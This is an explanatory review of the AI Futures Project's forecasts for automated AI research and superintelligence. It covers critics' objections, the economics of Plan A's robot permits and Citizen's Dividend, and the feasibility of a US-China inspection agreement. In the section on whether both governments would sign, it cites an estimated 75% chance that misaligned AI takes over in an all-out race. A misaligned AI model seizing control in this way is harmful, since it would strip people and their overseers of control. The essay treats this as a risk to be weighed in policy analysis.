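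| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December forecasts came with the new model. Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than the one the model produced from his inputs, partly because he allowed for shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. In the April update, the AI Futures Project gave his previous median as early 2032, a few months sooner than the figure published in December.

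Faster progress in coding was the main reason the dates moved earlier in April. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if the doubling time stays at four months. The team also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research soon, although many others did not.

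By August the team had two further ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. It preferred the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the team extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

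The other method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He warned that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year. If Anthropic slowed to OpenAI's rate once it became the larger of the two, the acceleration would disappear.

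Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The team acknowledged that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

Three months later, the same model was badly wrong in the other direction. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR's findings implied AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 is about 0.7, which is added to 1. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The group judged the world to be five months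 ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, though in August it had judged the world to be behind the scenario on a wider set of measures.

All the co-authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason, but they tried several methods of estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

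| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
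| The team's own model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data about Anthropic, often from its own staff. The last method also keeps only the small fraction of simulations that reached 1.7 so early. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those simulations may still mispredict what comes after November. When the team also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The co-authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They thought the modelling might contain errors, but that these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

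### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings when he wrote an explanation of its report, but he later became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that forecasters were changing their minds too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but he thought experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas before a main training run, was a likely driver. A company that gives its staff many more chips for experiments could make faster progress even if its AIs were no better at research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who likewise found that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

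Tadepalli's other objection was about what comes after automated research. People who expect slow progress usually say that AIs will lack data on work outside AI research. METR studied only AI research, so its results give these people no reason to change their minds. This objection weakens the 35% to 65% forecast much more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

Naam objected that AIs do worse at real work than on tests. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimated that AIs did real research tasks with 80% success only when the tasks took people no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes his allowance for vague instructions and faulty tools. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* curve overestimates the length of tasks AIs can do at that success rate by more than a hundredfold.

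The curve forecast horizons on METR's tidy tasks, so Naam's data don't test it directly. Naam acknowledges that Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected real work to be harder. But Lifland had allowed only for a factor of 20 between METR's tasks and real work in a company, and Naam's gap is more than five times that. Naam's comparison over time is more difficult to interpret, since researchers may give better AIs harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. His data are still more relevant than another benchmark to people who want to know when AIs will take over research.

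In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the revisions went in the right direction but partly corrected earlier failures to notice what AI companies were already reporting. He also worried that some people had begun to expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a serious possibility.

If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people will disagree about how much that should count against the team. In one of his weekly posts, Zvi compared this to Nate Silver giving Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 while others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver should, in his view, have lost only a little credibility. Zvi also pointed out that a well-calibrated forecaster should expect half of events to happen after their median date, and most to happen after the earliest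 median they ever gave.

He is right about the arithmetic, but it protects a forecaster only if others can score the probabilities. The 35% to 65% range for AIs that outperform top experts will be hard to score. If such AIs arrive in time, that outcome will have been less than twice as likely under the 65% forecast as under the 35% one. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a clearer test, since all the co-authors considered it likely. But they assumed no deliberate slowdown, and they are calling for one. If companies slowed down substantially, nobody could tell whether the forecast was right.

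### What other forecasters gained

The AI Futures Project has made its forecasts easier to argue with. Anyone can change the inputs of its public model and see how the dates shift. It has also defined its milestones so that a critic can accept one and reject the next. Under the definitions published with the model, an AI is superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how to measure that exactly, but it's clearer than "much better than humans".

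In January 2026 the team invited the public to predict that year's benchmark scores, AI revenues, uplift and public opinion. In April it tentatively planned to update its own forecasts every quarter. Regular updates let readers see each change and the reasons for it, but they also let a forecaster follow the news without committing to any forecast for long.

Other forecasts are usually later, but they are about different events.

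| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, which also has to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
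| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The figures come from the July list of AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. FutureSearch's estimate is the closest to *AI 2027*'s because its forecasters used the same definition, but they still expected the superhuman coder three years later than Lifland did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large studies of expert predictions, published its panel's dates for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median chance of that was 80%. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

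The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another. When the team published its model, an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction site Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. None of these forecasts takes METR's November report into account, so timing may explain part of the gap between them and the team's latest dates.

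There is better evidence that others use the team's terms than that the team changed the dates they forecast. Zvi and Tadepalli both frame their disagreements using the team's milestones, and Naam tests the team's curve against company data. FutureSearch gave its estimate in that form because the team asked for it. METR's influence on the team's own November forecasts is also documented.

There's no similar evidence that *AI 2027* moved the medians on Metaculus or at the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters were all watching the same models appear and would probably have changed their dates anyway. Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress resembles *AI 2027*'s progress multiplier, but that could be a coincidence too, because Davidson and others had modelled AI's effect on AI research before the scenario appeared.

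Agreement among people who know each other should also be interpreted cautiously. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's reading of METR's report before she published it, and Greenblatt helped with the modelling. Her post and the team's update four days later both point to very fast progress, but they rely on the same main source and involved several of the same people.

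## Economic growth, jobs and who receives the gains

Even if AI companies soon automate their own research, most people's incomes might not change much for years. *AI 2027* barely addresses this. In its chapter on late 2026, junior software engineers struggle to find work while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. After that, the story mostly follows OpenBrain and never explains in detail who gets paid when AIs do most of the work.

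*AI 2040* has an economics supplement and an interactive growth model. Because the AI Futures Project presents Plan A's effects as predictions, critics can fairly judge the economic figures as forecasts.

### The figures in Plan A

According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, companies in the story are running 60 million AI agents around the clock at 20 times human speed by 2033. If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, that equals the working time of about 5 billion people, more than the world's workforce. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put economic growth in 2032–33 at about 85% a year and say the governments limit it to one doubling a year. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, a newsletter on AI and economics, gives 50% for 2032. The figures are compatible because growth is still speeding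 up in 2032 and then settles at a little over 80%.

| Year | Work | Citizen's Dividend per American adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 62% of adults have jobs | – |
| 2032 | – | $45,000 |
| 2035 | AI does 85% of all labour | $1 million |
| 2036–37 | 8% of Americans have jobs | – |
| 2040 | – | $10 million |

The 62% is a share of all adults, including those who are retired, studying or looking after children, and it is close to today's figure. One reader of the scenario took it to mean that 38% of workers were unemployed, and a note was added to explain it.

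A footnote quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement says world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 180 years.

### From robots to permit fees

AI agents can design a factory but can't build one, so the growth in Plan A depends on robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post on LessWrong, shows why companies might want a great many of them. It calculates that a humanoid robot that replaces a worker at $30 an hour and runs all 8,760 hours of the year does about $260,000 worth of work. If the robot costs $30,000 to build, it pays for itself in about six weeks.

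In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed economists' models of robots that build more robots, and found that such machines typically speed up growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. The speed depends on how long one generation of robots takes to build the next. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects the process to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. It tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots built with today's physical technology, but with plenty of AI labour to direct them, could double in number in about a year.

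Plan A allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032. The whole world now has about 5 million industrial robots, so reaching 80 million takes four doublings. That would take 24 years at the recent pace of one doubling every six years, or four years at Forethought's pace of one doubling a year.

The dividend comes from the limit on robots and computing power. Companies need permits for both, and they bid against one another when they want more than the limit allows. They will pay up to what a robot earns beyond its other costs. In Plan A, a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032. If the permit lasts a year, that price is close to the $230,000 that the robot in the LessWrong post would earn beyond the cost of building it.

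Permits for 80 million robots at that price would raise $16 trillion. The government pays out most of its permit fees, and paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost about $12 trillion. The 2032 figures are therefore consistent, even without the fees on computing power.

Eighty million robots and a price of $30 an hour for their labour are consistent only if robots stay scarce. Working nonstop, that many robots would supply about 700 billion hours a year, more than twice what all American workers supply now. That much labour would normally sell for much less than $30 an hour, unless the economy had also found enough materials, energy and useful work for the robots.

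The limit also has to be tight enough to constrain production. Plan A lets the number of robots quadruple every year, which means doubling every six months. If industry can only double it once a year, as Forethought estimates, companies will have permits to spare and won't pay much for them. Six months is within the uncertainty of that estimate, and better technology could speed up production. But the government would be relying on a shortage of permits that might not exist.

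### What $1 million each would take

In 2035 the dividend costs $270 trillion a year. That is nine times what the United States now produces in a year (about $30 trillion) and more than twice what the world produces (about $120 trillion). The American economy would have to double a little over three times to reach $270 trillion, and a little over four times for the dividend to be only half of output.

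The growth rates in Plan A are just high enough to produce that many doublings, but the dividend grows faster than the economy that pays for it. The dividend rises 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while three years of 85% growth raise output by a factor of 1.85³, or about 6.3. The dividend's share of output therefore has to rise about 3.5-fold.

If the economy grew normally to $35 trillion in 2031 and then by 50% to about $52 trillion in 2032, the dividend would take 23% of output in 2032 and about 81% in 2035. For the dividend to take only half of output in 2035, the economy would have to be worth about $57 trillion in 2031, almost twice its present size. It would have to reach that size soon after the agreement had paused all new AI training.

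A dividend of 81% is possible if AIs and robots earn nearly all income and permits absorb most of what they earn. People could also invest much of the money, and an economy growing this fast would need that investment. But the dividend would leave little for the AI companies, which the authors expect to be the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI. The dividend's share of output falls later, because it rises tenfold from 2035 to 2040 while five years of growth at 80% raise output about 19-fold.

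Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he considers overvalued, joked that Americans would get their $1 million at about the time SpaceX was worth more than the world's annual output. The assumed growth rate needs defending, but the size of the $1 million figure is a poor reason to reject it, because an economy that nearly doubles every year soon produces figures that look absurd.

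### Whether output could grow that fast

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind does not expect 50% growth in 2032. In the passage quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says the economic model moves far too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that can replace almost all labour. Such robots have to be reliable, legal to use and integrated into organisations before they can start reproducing the machines used to make them.

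The authors replied that they had given detailed arguments for rapid growth and that Krier hadn't engaged with them. In the comments, one of them guessed that Krier doesn't believe AIs will ever fully automate robot and chip production, since under most reasonable models that would lead to fast exponential growth. A reader objected that someone can believe in superintelligence and still expect it to spread slowly. In the author's experience, people who talk about real-world bottlenecks usually turn out to expect weaker AI.

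In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. Yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, but the boom in Plan A starts within their 10 to 15 years, so it conflicts with their forecast.

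A simple example shows how AI could be very capable while growth stayed modest. Suppose half of all work is office work and half is physical, and people want the products of both in fixed proportions. AI then does all the office work at no cost. If every office worker moves to physical work, the economy can make twice as much of everything, but no more. Doubling output over 15 years amounts to growth of 4.7% a year.

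Robots that can do the physical half would remove that limit, so the disagreement about growth is mostly about robots. Plan A also avoids some of the delays Krier describes by putting AI-run industry in special economic zones. A new factory has no existing staff to reorganise, so it may not adopt AI as slowly as the hospitals Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It still needs power, minerals and transport from outside the zone, and each of these requires permission.

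AI companies' own forecasts are more cautious than *AI 2040*. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme case reaches double-digit growth. But the paper's scenarios end two years before Plan A's dividend starts, so they don't test the boom.

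### Whether people would still work

Krier has also posted a model in which people keep their jobs after superintelligence arrives. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or care for 10 patients in an hour, and a person can write one report or care for one patient. In the time it takes to care for one patient, the AI could have written ten reports, but the person could have written only one. As long as AIs are scarce, it therefore makes sense for people to care for the patients.

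One of Plan A's authors answered that a superintelligence could make much better use of the resources people need. The reply is strong because comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a wage they can live on. If the land and energy that support a person would earn more by running AIs, the person may not be able to afford them. A reader pointed out that customers might pay extra for things made by humans, and that people will keep competing for status. Both would keep some people in work, though probably not most.

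The limit on robots would protect jobs too. With a one-year permit at $200,000 and construction at $30,000, a robot costs about $26 an hour even if it runs nonstop. Anyone who does the same work equally well for less could keep their job. The dividend may therefore explain much of the fall to 8% employment, since few people with $1 million a year would take a job that paid $50,000.

A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong thought most people didn't want to live in such a world, and that $1 million a year of goods and services wouldn't compensate them for its new problems. The reader would rather pause AI development now and let the AIs of 2026 spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years.

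Existing cash experiments are of only limited help here. Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* describes one, funded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month. Recipients had more flexibility, spent more on basics and worked slightly less, but their physical health and long-term finances did not improve significantly. They lived in a society where most people had jobs, and they knew the payments would end.

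### Who would buy what the robots make

One Hacker News reader of *AI 2040* argued that mass unemployment would destroy the investment that AI depends on, because people without wages would buy less, companies would earn less, and lenders would stop funding data centres.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* records a similar argument among its readers, which began when one asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied by imagining landing on an alien planet and building ever larger automated factories. What the native animals bought wouldn't limit the factories' growth. This reader said the owners could sell to one another, or use the output in an economic or military arms race.

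This shows that output can grow without ordinary consumers, but it isn't very reassuring, because most people are in the position of the animals. It also doesn't account for credit. Someone who lends money for a data centre in 2028 expects the borrower to have paying customers in 2030.

Plan A proposes giving people the money as dividends. The first dividend, at $12 trillion, nearly equals all the wages and salaries Americans earn today, so it could keep up demand even if most of them stopped working. But it would come too late to prevent a recession if AI took a large number of office jobs in 2029 or 2030.

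Output could also fall without any shortage of demand. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, a post on the EA Forum, presents a simple model in which AI lowers wages and some people stop working because the pay is no longer worth it. Output falls until machines can replace workers completely. A dividend might deepen the fall, since people with another income can more easily afford to stop working.

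A LessWrong reader expected the announcement of Plan A to cause a market crash 30% to 50% as bad as the one that would follow if governments destroyed the whole chip industry. The reader thought investors would be unsure about how long the pause on training would last and about data centres in Mongolia that China had permission to bomb. Another commenter expected a smaller crash, since there would also be a good chance that the pause would soon end. The later boom is meant to repay investors, but it would only repay those who still had money by then.

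### Why owners or governments would share

*Job-Less Utopia*, a LessWrong post announcing a book, argues that democracy would ensure that wealth is shared. People who lose their jobs would be a majority and could vote for parties that redistribute wealth, and if that failed, the threat of unrest would persuade the owners to share it. A commenter replied that the owners could build robot armies or, less drastically, use AI for lobbying and policing. On this view, most people will lose their political influence once they no longer matter to the economy or the army.

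Plan A's order of events partly addresses the public's loss of bargaining power. Congress would set up the permits while most adults still had jobs and could strike, and the first dividend payments would arrive before AI did most of the work. A later government could still cut the dividend, and by 2037 recipients would have little to bargain with.

Some economists would rather give people property than cash. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares basic income with a national investment fund and with shares that each citizen owns. The fund and the shares both give citizens more control than cash, because shareholders can vote on what companies do. In the most extreme version, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and could switch it off. Plan A's dividend is paid in cash, so citizens get a very large income but no direct say over what produces it.

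Krier called the plan de facto nationalisation. The authors replied that the companies would stay privately owned, and one author described tradable permits as about the most libertarian way to regulate AI. They also said that publishing research would cut AI companies' profits dramatically, at least in the short run. A critic of their reply thought they still expected the companies to take over the economy, which Krier doubted.

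Competition makes a dividend harder to fund in most schemes. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models a basic income paid out of AI companies' unusually high profits. AI has to be more capable to fund the same income when firms compete on price, because there is less profit to tax than when a few firms control the best AI. Plan A deliberately creates competition by making research public. It can still raise money because the government creates a shortage of robots and chips and keeps the proceeds. This is clever, but it gives the government a financial interest in keeping robots and computing power expensive.

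### People outside the United States

The American government also pays adults in other countries except China, which has its own boom. About 4 billion people get an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035, according to Benzinga. Even $1,200 is more than the average income in the poorest countries. But in 2035 an American adult gets 100 times as much as a Kenyan or German adult.

The payments abroad cost $40 trillion in 2035, and the payments to Americans cost $270 trillion. If the government divided the total equally among all 4.27 billion recipients, each would get about $73,000.

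A commenter on *Job-Less Utopia* said the authors made the foreign payments smaller only to keep the scenario plausible. Smaller payments are a reasonable guess about what American voters would accept. But the American government in Plan A makes only good choices, and the authors were willing to have it publish its companies' research and put data centres within reach of Chinese forces. They could also have had it share the money more equally, so readers can't tell from the figures how the authors think it should be divided.

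In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, argues for a global dividend system and says planning for it should start now. Countries would need to agree on who pays for such a system, whereas Plan A needs only a decision by the American government. Other countries might prefer an agreement to a gift that the next president could withdraw.

### What has happened so far

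Some evidence supports *AI 2027*'s picture of a bad year for junior programmers. Kaitlin Cort, a software engineer who teaches programming, told the newsletter Blood in the Machine that the market for entry-level programmers was drying up, and that the few jobs her students found often consisted of checking code written by AI. This is one teacher's experience, and a weak hiring market can have causes other than AI.

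Cort helps run the AI Dividend, a programme that pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost jobs or income to AI. Its first $300,000 covers 25 workers, and the organisers hope AI companies will contribute more.

The Windfall Trust reports that, in OpenAI's data, senior staff and heavy users mostly work with OpenAI's coding agent, while individual customers mostly stay with the chatbot. An agent that completes tasks is much closer to the workers in Plan A than a chatbot that answers questions, so counting all AI users overstates how far the shift toward such workers has gone.

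Anthropic recommends investment accounts for citizens and insurance against falling wages now, more generous unemployment benefits if joblessness reaches recession levels, and payments like a basic income only if joblessness exceeds anything seen before. So in 2026 the company saw a case for preparation, but not yet for anything like the Citizen's Dividend.

Other proposals would start sooner. In April OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would invest in AI and other businesses and send the returns to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compares it to the Alaskan fund that pays residents a yearly share of oil revenue. Congressional candidate Alex Bores has proposed an "AI dividend" that would also fund job training and independent oversight of AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

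### Plan A with much slower growth

The table shows what a dividend could be if the American economy grew steadily from $30 trillion in 2026 and the government paid out a tenth of output. That would be a large sum, since all federal taxes together now raise about 17% of output. The last row instead starts from $35 trillion in 2031 and uses the growth rates in Plan A.

| Growth per year | Output in 2035 | Dividend per adult in 2035 | Year when output reaches $270 trillion |
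|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $36 trillion | $13,000 | 2137 |
| 4.5% | $45 trillion | $17,000 | 2076 |
| 15% | $106 trillion | $39,000 | 2042 |
| As in Plan A | $332 trillion | $123,000 | 2035 |

At the growth rate Moll and Imas consider reasonable, the American economy would not produce enough to pay everyone $1 million until the 2070s, even if the government handed out everything produced.

Permit fees would fall even further than the table suggests. Companies pay $200,000 for a permit only if they badly want more robots than the limit allows. With slow growth, they might never reach the limit, and permits would be almost free. This hardly matters if growth is slow because AI can't replace many workers, since people would still have their wages. The difficult case is if AI takes over much office work but robots remain clumsy and expensive. Millions of people would then need support, but robot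 fees would raise little money. Fees on computing power might bring in more, but Plan A would probably need ordinary taxes as well.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), two economists who studied how AI could affect the federal budget, say that policies that work well in different scenarios would be especially valuable. Anthropic's three steps fit that description because each depends on how many people are out of work. Plan A's rule of paying out most of the permit fees also adjusts automatically, but the payments depend on how profitable robots are, which could be quite different from how many people need help.

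The inspections, published research and limits on dangerous AI don't depend on rapid growth in the same way, because an AI could be dangerous in an economy growing at 4%. But a co-author wrote in reply to a reader that the plan's claims and policies make sense only if AIs can become much smarter than humans, and if even less advanced AIs can cause explosive growth. The safety measures make sense without explosive growth, but their political support probably depends on it. Voters who would accept foreign inspectors and a limit on technology in return for $45,000 a year might not accept them for $13,000 and higher taxes.

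## Whether the proposed agreement between the United States and China could work

Plan A's dividends and its years of research on guarded AIs depend on an agreement that neither government has proposed. The United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres for about a decade. Critics doubt that the two countries would sign one, that they could settle disputes under it, and that the world would still be safer if it broke down. Some critics would oppose the agreement even if it worked, because of the power it would give to governments.

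### How the agreement would work

Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten begins with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design chips for advanced AI, and only a few others, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Alexander considers this the easy part because something similar already exists.

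Next, they would look for the chips that companies have already bought. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors would use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of all chips. Owners would move them to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country would check that monitoring devices were in place and nobody had tampered with them. Alexander says these devices would take one or two years to develop.

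The authors assume that each side will cheat as much as it can, so they expect the missing 1.5% to end up in secret projects. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last indefinitely. Another is that treaties lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors won't be able to find everyone who might do it.

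Under total research transparency, nearly all the code and experiments at the sites where companies train AIs become public, but the trained models and most of the training data don't. The authors chose this rule because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects and want outside experts to be able to check a company's claim that its AI is safe. But secret projects can read the results too. The authors guess, very roughly, that about two-thirds of new algorithms would leak under this rule, compared with about half if researchers worked inside secure sites and auditors released edited reports. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the authors said that Plan A could also work with weaker transparency.

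With the chips under supervision, the governments can enforce their shared limit on AI capabilities. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still train the models, but regulators can ban methods they consider too dangerous.

The threat of mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to deter both countries from breaking the agreement. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains that American chips in Mongolia would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips in Canada would need the same from the United States. Either government could shut down its rival's data centres by withholding these messages or by bombing them. Chip factories and robots would be in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy. Each country would store, out of the other's reach, roughly as much computing power as it had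 before the deal.

### Whether both governments would sign

Plan A's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that their individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%, the same range that Hamamoto found. He also reports that they see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a late July interview with Kokotajlo puts the chance of adoption at 5% to 20%. If the 48% applies once governments have signed, the chance that they adopt Plan A and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 2% to 8% using Friedman's range and 3% to 10% using Rodriguez and Cox's.

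Plan A has nearly even odds of failing or being badly weakened within ten years, so it may not last much longer than the authors expect a full shutdown to last. Much of its advantage therefore has to come from the safety research done before that happens.

Friedman, who writes a newsletter, thinks Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both sides have reason to accept. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that Washington would refuse these concessions, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

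An example with invented numbers shows when both governments would sign. Suppose each values winning the race at 100, and losing it or a disaster that ruins everyone at 0. A safe agreement is worth 50 to each. The United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10%, racing is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72, so it refuses to sign. If it puts the chance at 40%, racing is worth 48, so it signs. If China thought its own chance of winning was only 20%, it would sign whatever the chance of disaster. If it thought its chance was 60%, it would sign only if it put the chance of disaster at one in six or higher.

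Lifland estimates a 75% chance that misaligned AI would take over in a race at nearly full speed. For an American president who agreed with him, racing would be worth only 20, so a deal that secured half the prize would be much better. A deal could therefore make sense for both countries, as the authors argue, but only if their leaders come to fear AI far more than most people do now.

The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China will expect to lose the AI race. American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other areas. 1a3orn is unsure whether the American lead will last, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether China would notice in time if it were. China, a rising and confident country, would have to decide within a few years that only one of the most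 invasive agreements in history could save it. 1a3orn suspects that the scenario assumes Beijing will come to share its writers' beliefs.

The reply concedes that the argument for why China would want a deal becomes much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. It adds that America would then have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind always does. That is true, but both countries have to agree, and whatever makes one keener tends to make the other less keen. The best time to sign might be when neither government knows who is ahead and both are frightened.

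Two other critics whom Zvi quotes go further. One thinks China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that locked in American superiority. The other agrees and expects America to insist on staying ahead. Zvi says that if they are right, there is probably no deal both sides would accept. He also points out that many peace treaties involved concessions that looked impossible until the day they were signed, and that governments' responses to Covid would have sounded absurd in January 2020.

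Friedman also argues that China's leaders might understand the dangers perfectly well and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI under international inspection. In his view, Plan A credits each country with the other's strengths. The Communist Party is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but not at independent auditing or telling outsiders the truth about military work. The United States has the opposite problem, because private companies own its data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate has to consent to treaties.

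This criticism applies even if Plan A's large assumption that America makes only good choices is true, because good choices don't give a president powers that belong to Congress. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought an alarmed government would take a shorter route and seize the AI companies using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in an emergency. In an election dominated by AI, the candidate with the simplest answer might win, and a takeover is much simpler than Plan A. The reader also doubted that private ownership could survive alongside a deal with China.

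Other countries would also have to cooperate. Alexander describes the places that make chips as the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". One of those places is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and the first step of the agreement would send Chinese inspectors into Taiwanese factories. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain for money, technology and security guarantees. Another critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, which China would choose partly because the United States could easily attack it. Zvi thinks this would be one of the easier problems if the money were good enough.

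Friedman would start with small steps that either side could reverse, such as crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or is behind schedule. Yet the story goes from immature prototypes to near-total supervision of the world's AI chips in about three years.

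The two governments' actions so far look more like Friedman's approach. The Daily Signal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the governments were considering regular talks about AIs that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons and attacks by people using open-source tools. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

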